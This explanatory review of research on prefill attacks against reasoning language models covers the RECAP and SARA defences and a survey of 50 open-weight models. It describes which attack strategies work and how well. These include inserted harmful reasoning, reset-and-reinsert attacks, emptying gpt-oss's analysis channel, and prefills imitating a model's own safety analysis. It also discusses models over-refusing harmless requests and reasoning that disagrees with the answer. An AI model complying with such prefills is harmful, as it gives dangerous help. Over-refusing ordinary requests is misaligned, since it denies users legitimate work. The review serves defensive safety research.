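RECAP also uses harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, paired with overly cautious prefilled reasoning. To get these prefills, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the 7B model on safety data until it often reasoned its way to refusing harmless requests. In one example, the user asks how to kill a Python process, and the prefilled reasoning concludes that the model should refuse. A model trained without prefills follows that reasoning and refuses, while the RECAP model abandons it and explains how to stop the process.

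Half of the harmful and easily refused requests get a prefill. For the other half, and for all maths problems, the model writes all of the reasoning itself. All the prefills exist before training begins, so the same set can be used to train several models.

### How the reward and the loss work

RECAP uses DAPO, an existing reinforcement learning method. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a scoring system rewards each one based only on the request and the final answer. Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, scores answers to harmful requests. A Llama model scores whether answers to harmless requests are actually helpful, and a checker verifies maths answers.

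Suppose a model generates 16 responses from the same unsafe prefill. Four recover and refuse, earning a reward of 1, and twelve follow the prefill and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each recovery gets a relative score, or advantage, of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the recoveries more likely and those in the failures less likely.

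The reward can ignore the reasoning because a model that follows a bad prefill usually ends up with a bad answer. Nobody has to specify what a good recovery looks like or where it should happen. However, a response with harmful reasoning and a safe answer still gets full reward.

The model learns by maximising

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\;\sum_{t=t_0}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(r_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}\big(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right],$$

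where

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(i,t)}{p_{\text{old}}(i,t)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}.$$

- The expectation 𝔼 averages over prompts x and the responses sampled for them.
- G is the number of responses per prompt, here 16. Response i is oᵢ, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, including any prefill, and t is a token's position in it.
- t₀ is the position of the first token that the model wrote itself. Without a prefill, t₀ is 1. With one, it is the position right after the prefill.
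- N is the total number of tokens that the model wrote itself across all 16 responses.
- p_new(i,t) and p_old(i,t) are two probabilities for token t of response i, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The first comes from the model in training, whose parameters are θ, and the second from the slightly earlier version that wrote the responses.
- rᵢ,ₜ compares how likely the two versions make the same token.
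- Rᵢ is the reward for response i, and Âᵢ is its advantage. R̄ and s_R are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards.
- ε_low and ε_high, set to 0.2 and 0.28, limit how far one update can push a token's probability.

DAPO also skips any prompt whose 16 rewards are all zero or all above a threshold, because there is little to learn from comparing those responses.

The second sum starts at t₀, so the loss excludes the prefill. If training included the inserted tokens, every successful recovery would also make the unsafe reasoning before it more likely, and the model would learn to write unsafe openings itself. The ratio rᵢ,ₜ would also be misleading for those tokens, since it is meant for tokens that the earlier version of the model generated.

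### Results with and without a prefill

Peng and colleagues trained two distilled R1 models, the 8B Llama version and the 14B Qwen version. They used 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same prompts with DAPO but no prefills. The test prefills came from the 1.5B distilled model, which had not generated any of the training prefills.

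The first four rows of the table give safety scores. XSTest and the harmless half of Fortress measure helpfulness, and the last three rows measure maths performance. Fortress is a set of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, with harmless counterparts.

| Test | 8B original | 8B, no prefills in training | 8B RECAP | 14B original | 14B, no prefills in training | 14B RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
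| StrongREJECT | 57.83% | 96.81% | 99.68% | 68.69% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful reasoning prefilled | 45.05% | 79.23% | 98.70% | 49.20% | 80.51% | 98.08% |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40% | 72.90% | 88.75% | 34.40% | 77.60% | 91.65% |
| Fortress | 60.83% | 68.86% | 86.84% | 57.91% | 67.85% | 80.17% |
| XSTest, harmless | 90.40% | 78.00% | 91.87% | 96.00% | 96.80% | 96.80% |
| Fortress, harmless | 90.00% | 82.80% | 91.80% | 95.00% | 95.00% | 97.60% |
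| MATH-500 | 81.00% | 82.20% | 83.60% | 86.40% | 88.80% | 90.00% |
| GSM8K | 90.32% | 93.71% | 93.72% | 95.20% | 97.19% | 97.77% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.00% | 66.67% | 70.00% | 86.67% | 86.67% | 86.67% |

When harmful reasoning was prefilled, the 8B model trained without prefills gave 65 unsafe answers to the 313 requests, and the 8B model trained with RECAP gave about four. For the 14B model, RECAP reduced the number from 61 to six.

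*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which trains models on 23 different answer prefixes per harmful request, isolates the effect of a prefill by subtraction:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply}\mid x,\hat y_{1:k})-P(\text{comply}\mid x).$$

The prefill attack rate (PAR) is the increase in compliance that a prefill ŷ causes. If unsafe answers are counted as compliance, the prefill raised the rate by 17.6 percentage points for the 8B model trained without prefills and by 1.0 point for the RECAP model. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the first model safe on plain requests, but much of that safety depended on the model writing the start of its reasoning itself.

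Fine-tuning on examples of safe reasoning helped much less. With a harmful prefill, the 8B model scored 60.4% after training on Jiang and colleagues' dataset and 59.4% after training on a similar dataset called STAR-1.

RECAP also improved safety on the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak and Fortress, which were tested without prefilled reasoning. GPT-4o was the main judge, but human labels gave nearly the same result. On 250 responses from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, three people rated 82.0% of the comparison model's responses and 92.8% of the RECAP model's as safe, while GPT-4o rated 82.4% and 93.6% as safe.

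Two measurements suggest that the RECAP model learned more than to detect the end of an inserted passage and reconsider its reasoning there. On WildJailbreak, where nothing was inserted, it reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of responses, compared with 43.9% for the model trained without prefills. When it was given an unsafe prefill, 68.9% of its first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of its own reasoning.

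### Harmless requests and mathematics

Safety training often makes a model refuse too much. Ordinary reinforcement learning did this to the 8B model, lowering its XSTest score from 90.4% to 78.0%. With RECAP, the score rose slightly instead, to 91.9%. The 14B model didn't have this problem, and RECAP didn't change its XSTest score.

Maths performance also held up, although none of the maths problems had a prefill. The AIME figures are the least certain because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. In a separate check with three random seeds, the 8B model averaged 72.2% with RECAP and 64.5% without prefills, while the original model scored 71.1%. Peng and colleagues don't claim that prefilling improved maths performance.

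The paper describes total response length as comparable, which is true for maths. But on StrongREJECT, the 14B RECAP model used about 554 tokens per response and the comparison model used 371, mostly because the RECAP model's answers were longer.

### How much to prefill, and with what

To find out which choices matter, the researchers retrained the 8B model on the 2,000 safety and over-refusal prompts, without maths. This time they added prefills only to the harmful requests.

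| Setting | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefills | 87.54% | 69.15% | 71.32% | 90.40% |
| 25% of harmful requests prefilled | 95.21% | 67.15% | 71.92% | 96.00% |
| 50% prefilled | 96.46% | 79.25% | 80.40% | 92.00% |
| 75% prefilled | 96.81% | 85.79% | 85.18% | 91.16% |
| 100% prefilled | 97.44% | 80.40% | 82.66% | 89.80% |
| Prefills of 100 words | 92.97% | 73.85% | 79.77% | 92.40% |
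| 300 words | 96.81% | 79.45% | 82.44% | 92.00% |
| 500 words | 98.39% | 83.71% | 82.99% | 91.20% |
| 700 words | 97.12% | 80.55% | 86.45% | 86.80% |

Peng and colleagues chose to prefill half of the requests as the best balance between safety and helpfulness. Prefilling 75% gave better scores on both jailbreak sets, but helpfulness on XSTest fell steadily as the share rose from 25% to 100%. This makes sense, since every inserted passage in this experiment came with a harmful request, so more prefills gave the model more practice at turning towards refusal.

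Jailbreak scores dropped when the share of harmful requests with a prefill rose from 75% to 100%. The researchers' explanation is that, at 100%, the model never practises starting its own reasoning about a harmful request. The effect can't be very large, because prefilling all the requests still gave better jailbreak scores than prefilling half.

Longer prefills probably helped because the model had to recover from reasoning that had gone further in the wrong direction. When the prefill was increased from the default 500 words to 700, helpfulness dropped and the safety results were mixed, with a lower WildJailbreak score but the highest Fortress score. The researchers suspect that the model had begun to rely too much on the inserted text.

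Small differences between these settings may be noise. If each series kept the other setting at its default, the rows for 50% and 500 words describe the same training, yet their WildJailbreak scores differ by 4.5 points.

The effect of the prefill's content is far too large to be noise. On another set of harmful prompts, the researchers compared unsafe prefills with safe ones:

| Prefills in training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | XSTest, harmless |
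|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning | 98.05% | 96.81% | 89.50% | 91.55% |
| None | 97.44% | 82.42% | 63.40% | 92.00% |
| Safe reasoning | 71.88% | 57.83% | 33.85% | 96.60% |

Training with safe prefills was much worse than training with none. A safe opening usually leads to a safe response, so nearly every response earns a high reward and the model learns little from comparing them. The model also gets less practice at starting safely on its own, which it has to do in normal use.

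The source of the unsafe prefills matters less. Qwen3-4B reached 99.68% on the prefilled StrongREJECT test whether its training prefills came from the 7B distilled model or from a small Llama model. It reached 80.21% without prefills in training.

### Replacing or restarting the reasoning

Peng and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to get around the trained recovery. In the first, they inserted a full harmful reasoning trace and closed the thinking block, so the model had to answer without any reasoning of its own. The 8B RECAP model scored 98.08% on StrongREJECT and the 14B model scored 96.49%. The models trained without prefills scored 70.29% and 73.48%.

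The second attack lets the model continue from the bad opening, which gives it a chance to recover. The attacker then adds a sentence telling the model to disregard everything so far and inserts the same opening again.

| Times the bad opening appears | No prefills in training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.23% | 98.72% |
| 2 | 70.29% | 98.08% |
| 3 | 69.65% | 97.44% |

By the third round, the comparison model gave 95 unsafe answers out of 313, and the RECAP model gave eight.

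These tests are useful, but neither attack adapts its wording to the target model. The harmful reasoning still comes from the 1.5B model, and the reset sentence is always the same. A determined attacker would try many openings and keep those that worked. The closest test to this used the GCG search to make the model start its reasoning by agreeing. The 8B RECAP model's safety score in that test was 88.08%, lower than with any of the inserted passages.

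The tests also leave out answer prefixes. Even when the attacker replaces all the reasoning, the model still writes the first word of its answer, so the results don't show whether a RECAP model would break off an answer that had already begun to comply. The largest model trained had 14 billion parameters, so the results also don't show how well the method works on larger models.

### Unsafe reasoning in the model's own words

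*Self-ReSET* (2026), which proposes a competing training method, tested one kind of tailored prefill, taken from each model's own unsafe reasoning and cut to various lengths. The table gives safety scores for the shortest prefills, those of length 500, and complete traces.

| Model and training | Length 50 | Length 500 | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled 8B, original | 17.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
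| Trained without prefills | 52.8% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| RECAP | 72.4% | 45.5% | 40.7% |
| Self-ReSET | 82.1% | 65.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 7.5% | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| Trained without prefills | 56.6% | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| RECAP | 60.4% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

RECAP's score of nearly 99% evidently doesn't carry over to this attack. On the 8B distilled model, RECAP still helped a good deal, but more than half of the answers were unsafe after the longer openings. On Qwen3-8B, it did better than reinforcement learning without prefills only with the shortest openings.

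The test was much harder than the one in the original paper. The untrained 8B model scored only 9.8% at length 500, compared with 45.05% when the openings came from the 1.5B model. The lower score is probably due in part to selection, since every opening here was reasoning that had already turned unsafe. Judging by the percentages, the test used only about 106 to 131 requests per model, so the small gap between RECAP and ordinary training on Qwen3-8B is three answers. The results also come from a rival method's paper, which may not show RECAP at its best. Still, someone who has the weights can easily collect a model's unsafe reasoning and insert it again, so these figures are probably a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve than figures from another model's openings.

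### Training against answer prefixes

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (November 2025), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues address the attack that RECAP leaves out. They argue that safety training gives early tokens a stronger learning signal than later ones, so learning remains incomplete for the later part of the answer. Their method aims to make refusal last beyond the first few tokens.

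To find the unfinished parts, they compare the safety-trained model with its base model in the middle of a harmful response. A token is "base-favoured" if the base model gives it a higher probability:

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})>\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Most of these tokens turned out to be punctuation, formatting and common words, and few had anything to do with harm.

Such tokens are weak evidence of unfinished training. Each model's token probabilities add up to one, so if two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Bach and colleagues also counted more of these tokens at the start of harmful responses than later, about 45 compared with 35, although safety training changes the start the most. They attribute the early ones to competition between the base and trained preferences.

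A test during generation is more convincing. At every step, the researchers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores for tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to how strongly it favoured them. This cut the success rate of a four-token answer prefix from 47.5% to 0.2%. Pushing a model away from its base version throughout the response clearly works against this attack, whether or not the theory about learning signals is right.

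That method requires running two models at once, so they then trained the effect into the weights. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose scores before normalisation, called logits, are

$$1.2\times\text{logits}_{\text{aligned}}-0.2\times\text{logits}_{\text{base}}.$$

This teacher amplifies the difference between the safety-trained model and the base model by a fifth. On harmful examples, a second term in the loss penalises large logits for the 100 tokens that the base model favours most. The training data consisted of 330 harmful requests with responses and 5,000 maths problems, and each pass took about five minutes on one H100 GPU.

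The researchers tested the result on 384 AdvBench requests, starting each answer with the benchmark's full agreeing sentence. Human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

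On Qwen3-8B, harmful responses fell from 369 to 63. Safe responses that explicitly discussed safety rose from 9 to 196, although the training didn't reward such discussion. Another 125 responses were safe but didn't explicitly discuss safety, so part of the improvement came without visible reasoning about safety.

These figures aren't comparable with RECAP's, because they come from prefilling the answer rather than the thinking block. The new method was compared directly with the earlier recovery examples only on Llama-2, where those examples cut attack success to 0.8%, almost as low as the new method's 0.5%. General knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed on any model. However, none of the reported benchmarks measures over-refusal, and a method that pushes a model away from its base version on harmful text could also make it more likely to refuse harmless questions on similar subjects.

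*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also found large differences between models. Its method, which targets jailbreaks in the prompt, reduced the average success rate of answer prefixes on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. Two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B ended at 5.5% or less, while Llama3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. The paper concludes that some models may still need training specifically against prefills.

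### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

RECAP's reward doesn't account for harmful reasoning before a refusal, but anyone running the weights can read that reasoning. SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), a method from September 2026, therefore also rewards safe reasoning.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, use three measures:

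- The safety-aware rate is the share of reasoning traces with at least one sentence that recognises the request as harmful and therefore refuses, stops or changes direction. Merely mentioning that something is illegal doesn't count.
- The safety score is the share of final answers that a classifier finds safe.
- The deceptive safety alignment rate, or DSAR, is the share of responses in which the reasoning and the answer disagree, one being safe and the other unsafe. Reasoning counts as safe if it contains a safety-aware sentence or if a classifier finds the whole trace safe.

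"Deceptive" is a strong word for the last measure, which detects inconsistency rather than intent to mislead. A low DSAR isn't necessarily good, because a model that follows harmful reasoning with a harmful answer is also consistent.

Prefills affected reasoning much more than answers in some models. On StrongREJECT, an unsafe opening cut the safety-aware rate of Google's Gemma 4 8B from 89.1% to 52.1%, while the share of its answers that were safe fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%. In gpt-oss-20b, both measures fell by less than two percentage points.

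Zhou and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal states. Harmful and harmless requests produced similar states just before the reasoning began, but clearly different ones just before the answer. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer. But two of the three models they examined were distilled R1 models, so such rewards could have shaped them only indirectly, through R1's outputs. The researchers also skipped the reasoning to reach the answer stage, so the clear separation there fits the earlier finding that distilled R1 models refuse far more often when the thinking block closes early.

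### How SARA scores a response

For a harmful request, SARA's reward is

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{cot}}\times R_{\text{SA}}+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{ans}},\qquad R_{\text{SA}}=1-\frac{k^*}{n}.$$

R_cot and R_ans are a safety classifier's scores, from 0 to 1, for the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning has n sentences, and k* is the position of the first safety-aware one, counting from zero. If no sentence is safety-aware, R_SA is zero. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is.

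For example, a response might have 20 sentences of reasoning, a safety-aware sentence at position 5, a reasoning score of 0.8 and a perfectly safe answer. Its R_SA is 0.75, so its total reward is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.80. The same answer after reasoning that never recognised the harm would receive 0.50. With an answer-only reward, both would receive 1. Because the two reasoning scores are multiplied, an early safety-aware sentence adds little to the reward if the rest of the reasoning is harmful.

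Zhou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and the 14B distilled R1 model on 2,000 prompts, half of them with counter-aligned prefills. For comparison, they retrained RECAP on the same prompts, using four responses per prompt instead of the original 16 and updating only a small set of added weights. The table shows the results on StrongREJECT with an unsafe opening.

| Model and training | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe answers | Reasoning and answer disagree |
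|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
| 8B, RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% |
| 8B, SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% |
| 14B, original | 32.9% | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| 14B, RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 19.5% |
| 14B, SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 15.3% |

RECAP produced safer answers than SARA but less safe reasoning. Which matters more depends on who can read the reasoning. For a service that shows only answers, RECAP is better. On the 14B model, about three of the 313 answers were unsafe with RECAP, compared with 13 with SARA.

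For an attacker who reads the whole output, the relevant figure is the share of responses with something unsafe in either part. Estimates from the table put this share at 29% to 30% with RECAP and 15% to 17% with SARA on the 8B model. On the 14B model, it was about 20% with RECAP and 15% to 20% with SARA, so SARA's advantage there may be small.

Even these estimates could be too low, because a trace counts as safe once it contains a single safety-aware sentence, no matter how many harmful steps the model wrote first. SARA's reward discourages writing those steps, but the measure wouldn't detect them.

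SARA trains on verdicts from the same judge that later measures its safety-aware rate, so it might have learned to write sentences that score well with that judge. Two judges not used in training also scored SARA higher than RECAP on the 8B model, by 15 and 18 points. Three people checked the automatic labels on 100 responses and agreed with 92 of the three-way verdicts on consistency, but none of those responses involved a prefill.

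### What the two rewards cost, and whether prefills are needed

If the goal is to avoid harmful text anywhere in the output, SARA may be more complicated than it needs to be. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the overall safety of the reasoning on the 8B model, 99.4% of answers were safe under the prefill, the same as with RECAP. Reasoning and answer disagreed in 15.6% of responses, close to SARA's 14.7%. Fewer traces contained an explicit safety-aware sentence (64.2% compared with 75.1%).

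Neither method was consistently better on harmless requests. On the harmless but difficult requests in OR-Bench, the 8B model answered 91.2% with SARA and 67.0% with RECAP, while the 14B model answered 96.8% with SARA and 99.6% with RECAP. Maths and general knowledge scores were nearly the same.

The researchers also retrained the models with both methods but without prefills, and the results for RECAP were mixed. On the 14B model, leaving out the prefills reduced the share of safe answers under attack from 99.0% to 92.7%, as Peng and colleagues' results suggest it would. On the 8B model, 99.8% of answers were safe without prefills and 99.4% with them. That model had started at 87.9%, so this attack may have been too weak to show a benefit. The prefills improved RECAP's reasoning on both models, raising the safety-aware rate from 51.8% to 57.8% on the 8B and from 53.7% to 70.9% on the 14B.

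Adding prefills to training lowered SARA's safety-aware rate on ordinary harmful requests without an attack, from 89.0% to 72.8% on the 8B model and from 90.2% to 80.4% on the 14B. The training and test prefills were made the same way, with a fixed opening followed by 100 tokens from the 1.5B model, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar text.

Neither method worked well against H-CoT, an attack that targets a model's safety reasoning and wasn't used in training. On the 8B model, 50% of answers were safe with RECAP and 52% with SARA. On the 14B model, 56% were safe with either method. The untrained models gave safe answers 16% of the time.

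## February 2026: Prefill attacks measured across open-weight model families

The experiments with RECAP and SARA used models of at most 14 billion parameters and a few kinds of prefill. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, reported how 50 existing models responded to a much wider range of prefills. The models belong to the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Kimi and GLM families. None had gone through RECAP, and 13 were base models with no chat training.

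### Two ways to count a success

The main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 plainly harmful requests, such as for help with chemical weapons. The researchers sent each request 115 times with a prefill (five variants of each of their 23 strategies) and 115 times without.

Let s be 1 if variant v of strategy j produces a response to request i that both judges count as harmful, and 0 otherwise. With N requests, the two main measures are

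$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_v s_{ijv},\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{j,v} s_{ijv}.$$

Suppose there are ten requests and two strategies. One strategy works on six requests and the other on five. Both work on two of the same requests, so at least one strategy works on nine. The best-strategy rate is 60% and the any-strategy rate is 90%.

The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who picks one strategy and tries five wordings of it, while the any-strategy rate applies to one who runs all 115 prefills and keeps whatever works. The second attacker has to find the useful response among many refusals, but another model on the same machine could sort the responses.

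### Results by family

The table shows results on ClearHarm for the largest chat or reasoning model in each group. For models with a thinking block, the prefill goes at the start of the reasoning.

| Model | Any of 115 attempts, no prefill | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
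| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | 0.6% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 1.7% | 43.0% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 shows the effect of prefilling most clearly. With 115 attempts per request, it gave harmful help on one of 179 requests without a prefill and on 173 with prefills. A model can look very safe in ordinary use, even under repeated attempts, and still have almost no protection against prefilling.

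For some older models, prefilling mostly saves the attacker time. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 93.3% of requests in 115 attempts without prefills, and prefills raised this only to 98.3%. The best prefill strategy reached 93.3% in five attempts, compared with 67.0% in five attempts without prefills. The 67.0% is presumably for the best of 23 groups of five.

DeepSeek-R1-0528 also complied with most ClearHarm requests without a prefill (83.2% in at least one attempt). This partly reflects the choice of requests. On the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, it complied with 21.7% without a prefill and 90.1% with one. Compliance varied much less between the two test sets with prefills than without them.

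### Larger models are not reliably safer

Size made little difference to the any-strategy rate in most families. The eight Llama 3 chat models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, had rates between 96.6% and 98.3%. But among the Thinking-2507 models, the rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4B to 77.7% at 30B and 84.4% at 235B.

The best-strategy rate shows differences between models more clearly than scores that are nearly all close to 100%. Among the original Qwen3 models, larger size did not consistently lower this rate, which fell from 81.6% at 0.6B to 55.3% at 14B but was 81.6% again at 32B.

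Qwen3-30B was somewhat more resistant than Qwen3-32B, with an any-strategy rate of 89.9% compared with 97.8%. Struppek and colleagues suggest that its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, may be responsible. However, one pair of models is weak evidence, and the 30B model was also much safer without a prefill (23.5% compared with 65.9%), so differences in training could explain the gap just as well.

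### Which prefills work

The researchers compared strategies on six recent models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking, both versions of Qwen3-Next, and gpt-oss-120b with an empty analysis channel.

| What the prefill does | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitates a system message that endorses full assistance | 73.7% |
| Cites an invented scholarly source on the topic | 67.5% |
| Introduces step-by-step instructions | 67.3% |
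| Agrees to help and names the request | 47.1% |
| Agrees to help in general terms | 19.6% |

Prefills that name the topic do much better than general ones.

Success rates varied widely between models. Prefills that introduced step-by-step instructions worked on 96.1% of requests for one of the six models and 11.7% for another. Prefills with invented citations worked on between 30.2% and 92.2% of requests, depending on the model. Answering in another language worked particularly well on gpt-oss and Kimi. This variation explains why GLM-4.7's any-strategy rate is 22 percentage points above its best-strategy rate.

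Strategies that garbled the text, such as reversing words or inserting emojis, usually failed. Claiming a legitimate purpose, such as university research, also usually failed and was among the three weakest strategies. One plausible reason is that the model can still consider whether to help after a stated purpose, whereas the natural continuation of an introduction to instructions is the instructions themselves.

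### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

The researchers say they count harmful reasoning as a success even when a refusal follows. But their headline figures include only successes on which both judges agreed, and the judges did not always treat such responses the same way.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-Next Thinking writes an organised list of harmful advice in its thinking block and then refuses. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scores the response 0.8 (4 out of 5), which passes the threshold for success, but Qwen3Guard labels it harmless, so the response fails the joint test.

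The table suggests that this happened often. It gives the best-strategy rate on ClearHarm under each judge alone and under both together. The best strategy can differ between columns.

| Model | Safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 88.8% | 99.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | 87.7% | 100% | 87.7% |
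| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 92.7% | 97.2% | 43.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, analysis channel prefilled | 19.6% | 64.2% | 17.3% |

The thinking models look far more resistant than their Instruct counterparts when both judges have to agree, but the advantage disappears under Safeguard's ratings alone. The paper calls Qwen3-Next Thinking meaningful progress, but much of that progress is probably in the final answer rather than the reasoning.

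The finding that gpt-oss-120b resists analysis prefills is better supported, because its best-strategy rate is also low under Safeguard alone. Its any-strategy rate is less certain. It is 25.1% when both judges agree, 40.2% under Safeguard and 84.4% under Qwen3Guard. The 84.4% figure is probably too high, because Qwen3Guard flagged at least one response to 46.9% of requests even without a prefill.

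### An empty analysis channel in gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests. Both models performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. An attacker who controls decoding can also use other methods, such as prefilling the model's response.

When the researchers prefilled the analysis channel, gpt-oss-120b usually wrote that the request was disallowed and then refused. Occasionally it ended its analysis almost at once and put harmful content in the final answer. The researchers therefore tried inserting an empty analysis message and prefilling the final channel. At least one strategy then worked on 99.4% of requests for gpt-oss-20b and on every request for gpt-oss-120b.

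This attack both removes the reasoning and forces the start of the answer. The study's baselines help separate the effects of these two changes. In the next table, the second column appears to show results when the attacker empties the reasoning block but the model writes the whole answer. All figures are any-strategy rates or, where no words were inserted, the equivalent over 115 attempts.

| Model | Normal reasoning | Empty block | Reasoning prefill | Empty block and answer prefix |
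|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled 32B | 77.1% | 8.4% | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2% | 14.0% | 99.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 8.9% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9% | 12.8% | 25.7% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6% | 29.6% | 25.1% | 100% |

An empty block reduced harmful responses from the R1 and Qwen3 models in the table, as ZeroThink did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but increased them from gpt-oss. This is probably because gpt-oss relies more on its reasoning to recognise harmful requests. Scoring can't explain the increase, because the judges had less text in which to find harm.

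The size of this effect depends on the requests. On StrongREJECT, emptying the channel raised the attack's success rate only from 0.3% to 6.4% on gpt-oss-120b and left it at 0.6% on gpt-oss-20b. Combining the empty channel with an answer prefix worked much better, succeeding on at least 93.9% of requests for both models on both test sets.

Prefilling the first words of the answer also cancels the protection that an empty think block gives R1 and Qwen3.

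The researchers also tried leaving out the analysis message and starting in the final channel. For more than 98% of ClearHarm requests, at least one strategy still worked, but the best single strategy's success rate fell from 90.5% to 77.7% on gpt-oss-120b, and the answers were generally less detailed.

### Imitating the model's own safety analysis

General-purpose prefills in the analysis channel mostly failed on gpt-oss, so the researchers wrote one for that model. They read its responses to borderline requests outside the test set and noticed that the model usually began with a short safety analysis. Their prefill imitates that analysis, adapts it to the request and concludes that the request is safe.

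This raised the success rate from 17.3%, the best result for a general-purpose analysis prefill, to 92.2%. The harmful responses averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies with an empty channel. The researchers report doing little prompt engineering. Chen and colleagues had reached similar rates on gpt-oss-120b with forged reasoning typed into the user's message, so exploiting the weakness doesn't require access to the assistant's turn.

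The 25% figure therefore describes gpt-oss's resistance only to 23 strategies that took no account of how it reasons. An attacker who briefly reads the model's normal output can do far better with a single prefill.

A similar approach worked less well on Qwen3-Next Thinking. A prefill that imitates the model's reasoning about harm succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. Ending the reasoning after that prefill raised the rate to 83.8%.

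Closing the reasoning block worked here, although newer Qwen models largely ignore a closing token that comes before any reasoning. A finished block with plausible reasoning in it may look more like the model's training data than an empty one. In the paper's example, though, the inserted text continues past the closing tag into the answer, so the answer prefix may have contributed as much to the 83.8% as ending the reasoning early.

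### What skipping the reasoning costs

The researchers measured the loss of accuracy with MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

gpt-oss-120b normally scores 96.2% on MATH-500, but with an empty analysis channel, almost every strategy lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. The simulated system message, the most successful strategy on average, lowered accuracy by 17.4 points. Invented citations lowered it by 37.7 points and introducing instructions by 33.9. Since the channel was empty in all of these runs, the differences between strategies must come from the words at the start of the answer. Some openings evidently leave the model room to work out a solution, while others lead it to state a result immediately.

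GPQA scores fell by an average of 14.8 points, from a normal 70.3%. The prefill that imitates gpt-oss's safety analysis lowered scores much less, by 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA. It leaves the model's reasoning open, so the model can still work through the problem.

Most prefill strategies reduced Qwen3-Next's accuracy on MATH-500 little or not at all, and a few prefills slightly improved it. The main exceptions were strategies that disrupted the text, which also worked poorly as attacks. Getting this model to comply therefore usually doesn't reduce its accuracy.

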